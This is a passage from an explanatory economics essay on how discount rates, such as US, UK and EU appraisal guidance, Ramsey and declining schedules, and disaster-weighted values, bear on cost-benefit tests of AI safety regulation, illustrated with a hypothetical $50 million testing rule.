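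Theory also gives a reason to expect the two rates to be close. In the simplest models of financial markets, investors buy bonds until the risk-free return equals their own δ + ηg. This is the Ramsey rule with investors' preferences in place of ethical judgments. Freeman and Groom write that "investors are also citizens", and therefore treat the bond yield as a second, imperfect measurement of the rate they want, settling on 2%. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues also favoured a mixture, with a median weight of 70% on ethical considerations and 30% on market returns. Among the philosophers surveyed by Nesje and colleagues, the median weight on ethics was 80%.

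The close match in June 2026 was probably partly a coincidence. By September, the British bond due in 2049 yielded about 0.6 percentage points more than the Ramsey estimate. The two methods support a risk-free rate of around 2% to 3%, but their agreement is not strong evidence for any exact figure.

### Can a market return guide decisions about the next century?

The case for a market rate is most convincing when investors can buy an asset that lasts as long as the rule's effects. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) gives real yields for up to 30 years, and the Bank of England's curve stops at 40 years. Few governments sell bonds that run beyond 50 years.

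Freeman and Groom suggest a way to use the yield curve for projects that extend beyond it. An official calculates the average date of a project's net benefits, weighted by their size, and uses the yield for that date. If a project pays the same amount every year for 79 years, the average date is year 40, so the 40-year yield applies. This is a reasonable approximation for a bridge, but it does not help with a single disaster in year 100, because the average date is also year 100. The official must still guess what investors will earn between year 40 and year 100, and raising that guess from 1% to 3% a year cuts the present value by more than two-thirds.

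Market interest rates also leave out the preferences of young children and of generations not yet born, as Broughel himself points out. This is a strong objection to treating a bond yield as society's view of how much the future matters. A defender of the opportunity-cost approach can reply that it does not matter whose preferences produced the yield. If capital earns 3%, investing will give future people more than a rule that returns 2%, and they would presumably prefer that.

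The reply works only if the investment reaches them. In the example, $50 million invested at 7% grows to $43 billion in 100 years if nobody withdraws any of it. If its owners spend each year's return, the fund still contains $50 million in year 100, and everyone who lived in between has had the benefit. Without the rule, developers might not invest the money but pay it to shareholders, who could spend it within a year. Even a government that set up a special fund could not stop its successors from using the money for something else, or ensure that it went to the victims of an AI accident rather than to people who were already safe and rich.

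Defenders have reasonable answers. Cost-benefit analysis normally requires only that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, not that they actually do. Governments also do not need a special fund, because each generation inherits roads, companies and knowledge from the last, and wasteful rules reduce that inheritance. A safety rule is not guaranteed to last either, since a later government could repeal it or stop enforcing it.

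These answers justify comparing a rule with realistic alternatives, and government debt is a good one over ten years, but they don't justify assuming that money saved on compliance would compound at 7% for a century. If the government would not invest that money for future people, the larger sum they might have received is no reason to deny them the rule's protection.

### Survival has no market return

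Suppose the fund did survive, and the accident in the example would threaten a million people. The rule would then reduce each person's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, and each would accept about $142 to go without that protection. A fund worth $381 million in year 30 could pay them all with money left over. When a small risk is spread over many people, investment can substitute for safety, because almost everyone who takes the payment will live to spend it.

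The substitution fails as the risk to each person grows. Someone who accepts $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk would not agree to certain death for $14.2 million. The fund cannot compensate her once she is dead, although it might help her children. A large enough catastrophe would also ruin the companies and governments that were supposed to pay the return, so the fund would lose value when people most needed it. If nobody survived, no one could receive the money. That includes people who would otherwise have been born later, whether or not never existing is a loss to them.

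A market return measures how many dollars one dollar will become if the market still exists and somebody is alive to own them. An appraiser therefore cannot use it to work out how much money would make up for the loss of the market and everyone in it. Using 7% instead of 2% for a catastrophe that kills everyone does not fix this, because both rates apply to exchanges between people alive now and people alive later.

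Investment returns can still help a government decide when to spend money on safety. If it invested $50 million at 3% for ten years, it would have about $67 million for safety measures, which might be more effective by then. Waiting makes sense if the danger lies well beyond those ten years and the later measures would work at least as well. Waiting would be a mistake if there were a serious chance of catastrophe in the meantime, because the larger budget would come too late to prevent it.

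## Which rates do governments require, and would an AI rule have to use them?

British officials now start with a discount rate of 3% when they appraise an ordinary safety rule. American officials must show results at both 3% and 7%, and European Commission officials would normally use 3%. These requirements come from guidance that governments write for their own departments, so whether they cover an AI rule depends on who makes it. A legislature, for example, can pass a compute threshold into law without using a discount rate.

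### The United States went from 3% and 7% to 2%, and back

The 2003 version of *Circular A-4*, OMB's guidance on appraising regulations, tells federal agencies to calculate a rule's net benefits at discount rates of 3% and 7%. If the rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a third calculation at a lower positive rate. The 3% and 7% results can conflict, as they do for the hypothetical $50 million rule if the accident would come in year 30. The circular has no formula for choosing between them.

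The Biden administration replaced this pair of rates in 2023. OMB's draft proposed 1.7%, based on a 30-year average of bond yields. OMB raised the rate to 2% in the final text, mainly because it switched to an inflation measure that usually rises more slowly. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article about the revision, explains that OMB also dropped the 7% rate and told agencies to use the shadow price of capital instead. The article attributes the changes partly to the fall in market interest rates.

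The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) defended its new 2% rate with the example of the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. Children receive the vaccine at about age 10, but the median age at diagnosis is 50. A health benefit worth $1,000 after those 40 years is worth $67 today at 7%, $307 at 3% and $453 at 2%. Most of the increase comes from the move from 7% to 3%.

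The experts who reviewed the draft for OMB disagreed about the change. Doubt was reasonable, since a rate that follows bond yields has to rise when yields do, and by November 2026 ten-year real yields were closer to the old 3% than to the draft's 1.7%. But higher bond yields do little to justify 7%, which is based on returns on private investment.

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular, with its 2% rate, and bring back the 2003 text, with its 3% and 7% rates. OMB has since updated some other discount rates, which are easy to confuse with these. Its 2026 notice, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, covers decisions such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building, and expressly excludes regulatory analysis.

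Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that issues a new rule to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal and find savings to offset the new rule's costs. For this requirement, agencies add up costs over an endless future and discount them at 7%. Suppose a testing rule costs developers $10 million a year forever, starting next year. Its present cost is $143 million at 7%, but would be $333 million at 3%. A high discount rate therefore makes a lasting rule look cheaper, although it also shrinks the savings from repealing an old one.

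The account leaves out benefits, so the agency would have to find the same savings elsewhere even if the testing rule prevented a catastrophe. The order exempts rules related to national security. Some AI rules might qualify, but an agency that regulated AI mainly to protect consumers could not count on the exemption.

### Britain cut its rate to 3%

The British Treasury used market returns until 2003, when it adopted the time-preference approach and the 3.5% rate. The rate fell to 3% for effects more than 30 years away and to 2.5% for those more than 75 years away, and from 2018 the Treasury limited net present value calculations to 125 years. Freeman and Groom's review, published on 30 June 2026, recommended a lower schedule of rates for ordinary projects and a much lower one for "social insurance" projects, which protect society in its worst periods. Freeman and Groom count regulations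 as projects.

| Years from now | Old schedule | Proposed standard rate | Proposed social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | Outside the calculation | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to its own block of years. Under the standard schedule, an official discounts a benefit in year 100 at 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45, and 2.25% for the last 25. The benefit keeps 7.8% of its value, compared with 5.1% under the old schedule. The rates in each schedule fall over time because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run.

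Freeman and Groom think that for effects more than 125 years away, small errors in the rate matter too much for any fixed schedule to be useful. They want officials to model the effects on wellbeing directly instead, which they call explicit welfare analysis. They recommend the same for policies large enough to change the whole economy's growth.

The standard 3% rate is a 2% risk-free rate plus a 1% risk premium. The 2% is rounded up from the Ramsey estimate (0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%). The risk premium is harder to estimate. The usual economic model gives a very low figure, and allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3% and 0.5%. Freeman and Groom think the time-preference approach could justify a total premium of 0.5%, whereas market evidence suggests 1.9%. They chose 1%, close to what their survey respondents favoured.

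The choice of risk premium could decide whether a safety rule passes a cost-benefit test. With a premium of 0.5%, the total rate would be 2.5%, and the hypothetical rule's benefit in year 30 would be worth $68 million today. With a premium of 1.9%, it would be worth $45 million, less than the rule costs. The result in this example depends on a technical judgment about risk, whereas most of the public argument about discounting is about how much the future matters.

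Freeman and Groom also changed what the extra percentage point is for. In the old 3.5% rate, it covered several risks without specifying how much each contributed, including the extinction of society and the chance that a project would become obsolete. They want officials to account for obsolescence by reducing the expected benefits instead. This is sensible for AI, because a test designed for today's models might be useless in five years. An official could reduce the test's expected benefits in the years when she expects it to be useless, without reducing the value of everything else the rule does.

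Freeman and Groom's advice to stop testing alternative discount rates is less convincing. They argue that the Treasury should have one best estimate of social value for each level of risk and each date, and that officials should publish the undiscounted benefits year by year if a policy affects later generations, so that ministers can consider fairness separately. But they also describe long-term appraisals as "hypersensitive" to the rate, and ministers would probably want to know if a rule passes at 2.5% but fails at 3.9%.

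### What the Treasury accepted

The Treasury published its response to the discount rate review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% headline rate in his Budget. The University of York, where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the discount rate every five years.

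Those totals do not show whether ministers accepted the recommended 1.5% rate. Agreement to a headline rate of 3% does not show this either, because Freeman and Groom proposed 1.5% as an exception to it. Until the Treasury's guidance confirms the lower rate, an appraiser should treat it as the reviewers' advice, not government policy. Even under their proposal, a department that called its AI rule social insurance would have to persuade the Treasury that the benefits would come mainly in periods of severe decline.

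In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the consultant Hayden Holmes contrasts the Treasury's new rate with a yield of around 5% on five-year government bonds. The gap is smaller than it appears because the bond yield is nominal and the Treasury's rate is real.

### The European Union has a rate but did not use it on AI catastrophes

The European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, its manual for assessing new laws, recommends a real discount rate of 3%. The edition in force when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 recommended 4%.

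The discount rate had no bearing on catastrophic risk in that proposal, because the Commission's impact assessment did not discount any benefit from preventing a catastrophe. The assessment estimated compliance costs in euros, including about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, but described the gains in safety and fundamental rights mostly in words. Legislators added the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations for the most capable general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the original assessment could not have covered it.

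The next table applies the American, British and European rates to the $50 million rule and holds the value of a life constant. For simplicity, it also holds the American and European rates constant.

| Guidance | Benefit today if the accident is in year 5 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 text: 7% | $101 million | $19 million | $0.2 million |
| US, 2003 text, and EU: 3% | $122 million | $59 million | $7 million |
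| US, 2023 text: 2% | $129 million | $78 million | $20 million |
| UK, old schedule | $120 million | $51 million | $7 million |
| UK, proposed standard schedule | $122 million | $59 million | $11 million |
| UK, proposed social insurance schedule | $132 million | $91 million | $48 million |

The rule passes under all the guidance if the accident would come in year 5. If it would come in year 30, the rule fails only at the American 7% rate. If it would come in year 100, the rule fails under all the guidance, though only narrowly on the social insurance schedule. Choosing among the schedules other than the 7% rate would change the size of the net benefit but not the decision.

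### Which AI rules have to go through this?

In the United States, the duty to weigh costs and benefits comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires federal agencies to carry out the fullest analysis for rules that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. A rule for a handful of AI developers might cost less than that, but its benefits also count towards the $100 million. In 2025, President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had been exempt.

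In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers report any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A proposal for a compute threshold like this is an agency rule, so the White House can review it and ask for an analysis under *Circular A-4*. Some rules that concern military or foreign affairs are exempt.

Neither Congress nor state legislatures have to follow the circular when they pass laws. When California passed its 2025 frontier AI law, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, legislators did not need to show that its benefits exceeded its costs at a discount rate of 3% or 7%. Voluntary agreements between AI companies and the government also fall outside these requirements, because no agency is making a rule.

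The distinction is less clear once a law takes effect. An agency would usually have to appraise its own decisions if Congress told it to decide which models need testing, but it would have little to appraise if Congress wrote the threshold and the tests into the law. Legislators who don't want a 7% discount rate to block a safety rule therefore have a reason to settle the details themselves, even though an agency could update them more easily as the technology changes.

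The British government must do somewhat more when it proposes legislation. Departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), its regularly updated appraisal manual, when they plan significant public spending. The manual says they should also use it to appraise regulations, which they do in regulatory impact assessments. A government bill to regulate AI would normally come with such an assessment, but Parliament could pass the bill even if the costs exceeded the benefits.

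### How a court could review the discount rate

Nobody can win in an American court just by showing that an agency departed from *Circular A-4*. The circular is internal guidance, and Executive Order 12866 creates no rights that people can enforce against the government. A developer would instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The discount rate matters if the law requires the agency to compare costs with benefits, or if the agency relies on such a comparison to justify its rule. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a serious flaw in such an analysis can make the rule unreasonable.

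In the best-known example, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), another appeals court overturned most of an asbestos ban by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Among other criticisms, the judges said that an agency that discounts costs must also discount benefits, even if the benefits are human lives. They also objected that the EPA had not calculated costs and benefits beyond 2000 but still relied on unquantified benefits from later years.

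An agency that regulated frontier AI could easily repeat this second mistake, because compliance costs are fairly predictable for a few years and the benefits could come much later. It could reduce the danger by using the same period for both and explaining its assumptions about later years. A judge would ask whether the agency had given reasons for its choice of rate, considered the objections and treated costs and benefits consistently, but would be unlikely to decide whether 2% is better than 3%.

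If an agency wanted to rely on 1.5%, it would be safest to report results at 3% and 7% as well and explain why it gave them less weight. An agency that wanted to repeal an AI rule would likewise be vulnerable if it used only 7% and ignored evidence that the rule's benefits were large at 3%. Some laws also forbid agencies to consider costs when they set a standard, and the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act this way in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). An appraisal could not justify a standard that such a law did not allow, whatever discount rate it used.

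### Leaving a benefit out

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution, saying the estimates were too uncertain. It still counted compliance costs in dollars.

Leaving out a benefit can matter far more than the discount rate. If the accident in the example would come in year 5, raising the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the benefit by about a fifth, while omitting it cuts it to zero. An official can mention the avoided deaths elsewhere in the document, but the calculated net benefit will still be a loss of $50 million. Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the benefit out, because doing so amounts to estimating it at zero, which is too low if the rule is likely to save any lives.

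An agency would find it even easier to leave out the benefits of an AI safety rule, since it has no past catastrophes to estimate them from. A better approach, given in the 2003 circular, is to calculate how large an unquantified benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. For a catastrophe, the agency can calculate the break-even probability, which is the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the rule's cost.

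If the accident in the example would happen in year 5, the $50 million rule has to reduce its probability by 0.41 percentage points to break even at a 3% discount rate, or 0.49 at 7%. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether testing would achieve that, but the choice of rate would make little difference. If the accident would happen in year 30, the required reduction is 0.85 percentage points at 3% and 2.7 at 7%. The accident has only a 2% chance of happening without the rule, so at 7% the rule's costs would exceed its benefits even if it eliminated the risk.

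## Should the rate fall for benefits further in the future?

The British discount rate falls for benefits further in the future, whereas the American and European rates are the same for every year. The main argument for a falling rate starts from the fact that nobody knows what the right rate will be, and it does not require governments to care more about distant generations.

### Average the discount factors, not the rates

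Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the argument about the return on capital, which nobody can forecast a century ahead. Suppose an appraiser thinks the return will be either 1% or 7% forever, with equal odds. To find what a future dollar is worth today, she should work out its value in each case and average those values, rather than discount at the average rate of 4%. A dollar in year 100 is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is 18.5 cents, which is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.7%. Discounting at 4% would give only 2 cents.

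Economists call 1.7% the certainty-equivalent discount rate for year 100. In general, if each possible rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the certainty-equivalent rate R for year t satisfies

1/(1 + R)^t = p₁/(1 + r₁)^t + p₂/(1 + r₂)^t + …

A dollar received in year 10 is worth 91 cents today at 1% and 51 cents at 7%, so both cases affect the average, and the certainty-equivalent rate is 3.5%. By year 100, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average. As the horizon lengthens, the certainty-equivalent rate approaches the lowest rate that the appraiser considers possible.

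Averaging the discount factors instead of using 4% changes the result for the $50 million rule only at some accident dates. If the accident would come in year 5, the benefit is worth $118 million with averaged factors and $117 million at 4%, so the rule passes either way. For an accident in year 30, the figures are $62 million and $44 million, so the rule passes only if the appraiser averages the factors. For an accident in year 100, the figures are $26 million and $3 million, and the rule fails either way.

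The 1.7% is an average over the whole century. The rate for discounting a benefit from year 101 to year 100 is lower, at 1.02%. Official schedules such as Britain's list these year-to-year rates, called forward rates, which fall faster than the average.

Weitzman's argument applies only if the project is small compared with the economy and its results don't depend on how the economy does, so a rule whose benefits come mainly in disasters needs a further adjustment. The uncertainty must also persist. If returns bounced around a known average, high and low years would tend to cancel out. Weitzman replied that nobody knows the long-run average either. He added that returns don't have to stay low forever. If they could stay low for several centuries, the argument holds for those centuries.

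### Gollier's puzzle

In 2004, the economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. He calculated what a dollar invested today would become, rather than what a future dollar is worth today. After 100 years, the invested dollar would grow to $2.70 at 1% and $868 at 7%. The average is $435, the same as growth of 6.3% a year, so a rule that costs a dollar today would need to deliver $435 of benefits in year 100.

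| Years from now | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |

Gollier's method averages future values, which makes the discount rate rise towards the highest possible one as benefits get further away. Under this method, a benefit of $142 million in year 100 is worth about $330,000 today, compared with $26 million under Weitzman's.

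Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They point out that both calculations add up dollars without considering how much good each dollar does. In their model, people learn the return on capital just after the government has decided on the project, and then choose how much to save. If η is 1, people in year 100 will consume about 320 times as much in the 7% case as in the 1% case, so an extra dollar will do them about 1/320 as much good. An appraiser who averages future values should therefore give the $2.70 a weight of 99.7% and the $868 a weight of 0.3%. The weighted average is $5.39, and one dollar divided by 5.39 is 18.5 cents, which matches Weitzman's answer.

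When η is 1, Weitzman's calculation needs no correction, because people consume the same amount today whichever return they expect. With other values of η, both methods need weights, but they still agree, and the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one. Gollier and Weitzman do not claim that their model is realistic, but it shows that the rising rate comes from treating a dollar as worth the same to the very rich as to everyone else.

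### Uncertain growth in the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, takes growth as known. If growth is uncertain, the rule gains a precautionary term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Here g is the growth rate of expected consumption, and σ is the volatility of growth, which measures how far a typical year's growth departs from the average.

The term exists because people lose more from a bad outcome than they gain from an equally large good one. Suppose η is 1 and average consumption in some future year will be $40,000. If that figure is certain, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/40,000. If consumption is equally likely to be $20,000 or $60,000, the value is proportional to the average of 1/20,000 and 1/60,000, which is 1/30,000. The extra dollar is worth a third more under uncertainty, although average consumption is the same. We should therefore set more aside for an uncertain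 future, and the discount rate should be lower.

With ordinary data, the effect is tiny. British household consumption had a volatility of 2.8% from 1948 to 2024, which lowers the rate by 0.11 percentage points if η is 1.25 and by 0.24 if η is 2. Freeman and Groom, who define average growth slightly differently, get 0.16 points if η is 2.

The precautionary term is also the same at every date if each year's growth is independent of the last. Good and bad years then partly offset each other, so total growth over 100 years is only ten times as uncertain as growth over one year. If one bad year made every later year equally bad, total growth would be 100 times as uncertain, and the precautionary term would increase with the horizon.

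For example, suppose growth will be either 0.5% or 2.5% a year forever, with equal odds. With a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.25, the Ramsey rate is 1.1% if growth is low and 3.6% if it is high. Averaging the discount factors gives a rate of 2.1% for benefits arriving in year 30 and 1.7% for those arriving in year 100. If growth were certain to be 1.5%, the rate would be 2.4% in both years. Gollier's puzzle does not arise here, because these discount factors already reflect how rich people will be.

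### What two centuries of British data support

The case for a falling rate therefore depends on how persistent the uncertainty about growth is. Britain's first falling schedule, introduced in 2003, relied on a model of American interest rates from 1798 to 1999, without testing how persistent that uncertainty was in Britain. Freeman and Groom call using this model "somewhat incongruous" for a government that bases its rate on time preference.

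For their 2026 review, they used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 instead. The table gives the risk-free rate under several assumptions about growth, with a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.25. Each figure is an average over the whole period from today.

| Assumption about growth | Year 1 | Year 30 | Year 75 | Year 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is independent | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% |
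| Some growth carries over to the next year | 2.73% | 2.71% | 2.71% | 2.71% |
| Permanent growth rate unknown, range based on the last 50 years | 2.58% | 2.33% | 2.01% | 1.76% |
| Permanent growth rate unknown, range based on historical breaks since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.78% | 1.61% | 1.47% |
| Permanent growth rate unknown, range based on 16-year blocks since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.69% | 1.43% | 1.23% |

The first two rows are almost flat because growth in the raw data varies too little and persists too little from year to year. The correlation between one year's growth and the next was only 0.12 from 1948 to 2024, which could easily be chance. Models in which the economy moves between good and bad periods also gave nearly flat rates, as long as the bad periods eventually ended. The rate fell substantially only when Freeman and Groom treated past periods of growth as conditions that might become permanent,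 which they call structural uncertainty. From these models they concluded that the forward rate should fall by about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and little after that.

Growth has differed between periods, but past data cannot establish that any period's growth could last forever. British consumption per person grew by about 2.9% a year from 1976 to 2000 and 0.8% a year from 2001 to 2025. We have to judge whether the slowdown is temporary. Freeman and Groom had to make a similar judgment about the pandemic. One version of their model identified the collapse of 2020 as a separate state of the economy. Treating that state as possibly permanent produced implausibly negative discount rates, and they left that version out of their main results. Their preferred model also assumes that permanent growth cannot be below zero, which is reasonable for a central estimate but excludes the futures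 that would lower the rate most.

Freeman and Groom's survey respondents forecast slower growth, which is a separate reason for a lower long-term rate, even without uncertainty. At an η of 1.25, a slowdown in annual growth from 1.5% to 1% would lower the Ramsey rate by about 0.6 points.

The evidence supports a modest fall in the discount rate for benefits further in the future. This fall affects the present value of a benefit in year 100 less than the choice between a constant 2% and a constant 3% rate does.

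### Uncertainty about facts and disagreement about values

Weitzman extended his method in 2001 by asking 2,160 economists what rate to use and averaging the discount factors their answers implied. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) gives the formula that fits those answers, r(t) = 1.78/(45.1 + t). The forward rate starts at 3.9% and falls to 1.2% by year 100.

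How much the rate should fall depends on what the economists were disagreeing about. If they were all forecasting the same fact, such as the future return on capital, the average of their 2,160 forecasts should be more reliable than a single forecast. Freeman and Groom argued in 2015 that the schedule should then reflect uncertainty about the average forecast, which is much smaller than the spread among forecasters. The spread in Weitzman's formula is about three percentage points. If the forecasters' errors were independent, the uncertainty about their average would be less than 0.1 points, and the rate would barely fall. Economists rely on much of the same data and theory, so their errors are probably related and the true uncertainty is larger.

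If the economists disagreed about ethics, the average of their answers is a compromise between values rather than an estimate. Suppose one citizen would discount at 1% and another at 7%. Averaging their discount factors values a dollar in year 100 at 18.5 cents, and 99.7% of that comes from the citizen who discounts at 1%. Averaging their rates gives 4%, which values the same dollar at 2 cents. Evidence about the economy cannot show which compromise is fair.

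Dong and colleagues measured how much this choice can matter, using a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. Respondents made hypothetical choices between rewards now and a year later, and between safer and riskier lotteries. Dong and colleagues converted the answers into values of δ and η by matching their range to that of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues. They then used each person's values to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne.

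A person with average preferences would put the cost at $5.40 a tonne, but the average of the individual figures was $30.50, 5.6 times as much. In other versions of the model, that ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195. The median individual figure was only $7, and about 77% of respondents had preferences implying a figure below the average. A government that charged $30.50 would be following a patient minority, and Dong and colleagues describe the result over very long periods as a "dictatorship of the patient". The size of the effect is uncertain because they could not test whether people's private choices over one year match what they want governments to do over centuries.

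The best defence of this kind of averaging is that cost-benefit analysis already adds up what different people would pay. If a few people would pay a lot for a park, that can justify building it even if most people hardly care. The same could apply to protecting the distant future. But if everyone pays the same tax, most people may pay more than they think the protection is worth, and a majority could vote against it.

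Gollier's puzzle also arises when the two citizens differ only in their values. If an official asks them how many dollars in year 100 would make up for losing one today, their answers average $435. In the economic version, she could correct this figure because she knew the dollars would go to richer people. Here she has no such fact to use, so she would have to decide how much weight each citizen deserves and defend that decision.

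Extreme views make the problem worse. In other work on climate change, Weitzman found that even a tiny probability that δ is close to zero can make the expected harm very large. Averaging over every ethical view could therefore produce a result that depends mainly on a view almost nobody holds. Choosing δ openly and averaging only over growth and returns would be clearer.

### When a falling rate leads to broken plans

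A government whose discount rate falls over time may choose a project now that its successors would not have chosen. Freeman and Groom give an example in which δ is 0.5% for the next 30 years and zero afterwards, out of respect for future generations. With an η of 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2.5% for 30 years and then 2%. The government can spend £35 on a project that returns £100 in year 40 or on one that returns £125 in year 50. Today the first is worth £38.67 and the second £39.58, so the government picks the second. Thirty years later, the returns are 10 and 20 years away, and officials following the same guidance discount both at 2.5%. To them the first project is worth about £78 and the second about £76, so they would have preferred the first.

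This is a real objection, because nobody has learned anything in those 30 years and the original officials could have predicted the disagreement. They acted for the sake of people who would have chosen differently. The same problem arises when a government averages over citizens' values. With the two citizens who discount at 1% and 7%, today's forward rate for year 30 is about 1.9%. If citizens are still equally divided in year 30 and average their discount factors again, their rate will start at about 4%. To keep to the original plan, they would have to give the citizen who discounts at 1% 85% of the weight.

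A change of plan is harmless if it reflects learning. Suppose the schedule falls because growth might turn out to be low, and after 30 years growth has clearly been high. If officials then use a higher rate and drop a long-term project, they are doing what the original officials would have wanted in that situation. To tell the two cases apart, an appraiser can ask whether today's officials would agree with their successors if they had the same information. They would agree about growth, but in Freeman and Groom's example they would still disagree about δ.

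A rate that falls because of a forecast for particular dates is also consistent. If growth is likely to be slower in the 2080s than in the 2030s, officials in the 2080s will use the slower growth too. A lower δ would also be consistent if society were becoming more patient and later officials used the lower figure.

The practical danger is that a government justifies a falling schedule by uncertainty about growth, then restarts the same schedule every year however growth turns out. It would be ignoring what it had learned, and could keep changing its mind for no good reason. Regular reviews help if officials use them to update both the starting rate and how fast it falls. Because a later government could repeal an AI testing rule, officials should also record which assumptions about growth made the rule's distant benefits seem worth the cost, so that their successors can check whether those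 assumptions still hold.

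## Should a rule that pays off in disasters be discounted at a lower rate?

The argument for a falling rate applies to benefits that do not depend on how the economy is doing. But many of the benefits of a rule that prevents disasters would come in situations where people would otherwise be much poorer. An extra dollar does more good when people are poorer, which is a reason to discount those benefits at a lower rate.

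### Beta and the price of risk

Economists usually make the adjustment with this formula:

project's discount rate = risk-free rate + β × price of risk

Beta (β) measures how strongly a project's benefits rise and fall with total consumption. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) defines it as an elasticity, so if β is 2, the benefit is 2% higher when consumption is 1% higher. The price of risk is the risk premium for a project with a beta of 1. A project's discount rate rises with its beta, which is positive if its benefits are largest in booms and negative if they are largest in slumps.

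Estimates of the price of risk differ by a factor of about 40. In the simplest model, it equals η times the variance of consumption growth, which comes to 0.1 percentage points with an η of 1.25 and Britain's consumption volatility of 2.8%. But Freeman and Groom estimate that investors expect British shares to earn 5 to 5.5 points more than safe assets. For public projects, they lower this to 4 to 4.5 points, partly because some of the return compensates investors for taxes and trading costs.

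Suppose a safety rule has a beta of −1 and the risk-free rate is 2%. The rule's discount rate is 1.9% using the theoretical price of risk and −2.25% using the middle of the market range. A benefit of $142 million in year 30 is worth $81 million today at the first rate and $281 million at the second.

Beta is hard to estimate too. Freeman and Groom put it at 0.4 to 0.5 for the average public project, using data on private companies in fields such as health care and utilities. From 1999 to 2014, Norway let officials vary the discount rate with a project's risk. It stopped partly because sectors applied the adjustment inconsistently. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend the same premium for nearly every project, with "social insurance" as the main exception.

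### The theorem that would exempt governments

In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments should ignore a project's risk. Suppose a project's result is equally likely to be £100 million better or worse than expected. If 50 million taxpayers share the difference, each gains or loses only £2. The cost of bearing a small risk is roughly proportional to the square of the amount at stake. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's stake, which cuts each person's cost to a quarter and halves the total. With enough taxpayers, the total cost approaches zero, and the government can discount the expected benefit at the risk-free rate.

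The theorem requires the government to collect all the benefits and pay all the costs, then pass the net result on through taxes. It also requires the net result to be unrelated to people's other income. Freeman and Groom reject the conclusion mainly because the second condition rarely holds. For example, a new railway carries more passengers when the economy is strong, so its benefits tend to rise and fall with people's other income, however many people share them.

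A rule against disasters violates the second condition in the opposite direction because it helps when everyone is poorer, so applying the theorem would undervalue it. The first condition also fails if the rule's main benefit is survival, which a government cannot collect and redistribute.

### What a dollar is worth in a disaster

Imagine a rule that pays one dollar only if a disaster has cut everyone's consumption by 40%. With an η of 1.25, the dollar does 1/0.6^1.25, or about 1.9, times as much good as it would in normal times. An official could simply multiply the benefit by 1.9 and discount it at the risk-free rate. (Strictly, the multiplier should be slightly lower, because a certain dollar would also arrive in the disaster. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, the figure is 1.86.)

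The official can get the same result by lowering the discount rate, but has to spread the factor of 1.9 over the years until the disaster. With continuous compounding, the deduction is 64 percentage points divided by the number of years. Freeman and Groom instead propose deducting a fixed half a percentage point from the risk-free rate. The table compares the two deductions.

| Years until the disaster | Deduction needed to raise the value by 89% | Rise in value from a fixed half-point deduction |
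|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8 points | 2% |
| 30 | 2.1 points | 16% |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 64% |

The fixed deduction is a poor fit because the extra value of a dollar depends on how poor people are when it arrives, not on how long they have waited. It adds the least weight to benefits when a disaster comes in the next few years. If consumption returns to normal two years after a disaster, benefits that arrive in the third year deserve no extra weight, but the deduction still gives them some.

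Deaths avoided need different treatment because people who have become 40% poorer would also pay less for safety, so their VSL would fall. If a year of life brings them as much wellbeing as before, the fall in VSL exactly cancels the factor of 1.9. If VSL falls only in line with income, saving a life in the disaster is worth about 14% more than in normal times. An official who multiplied today's VSL by 1.9 would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of a rule that mainly saves lives.

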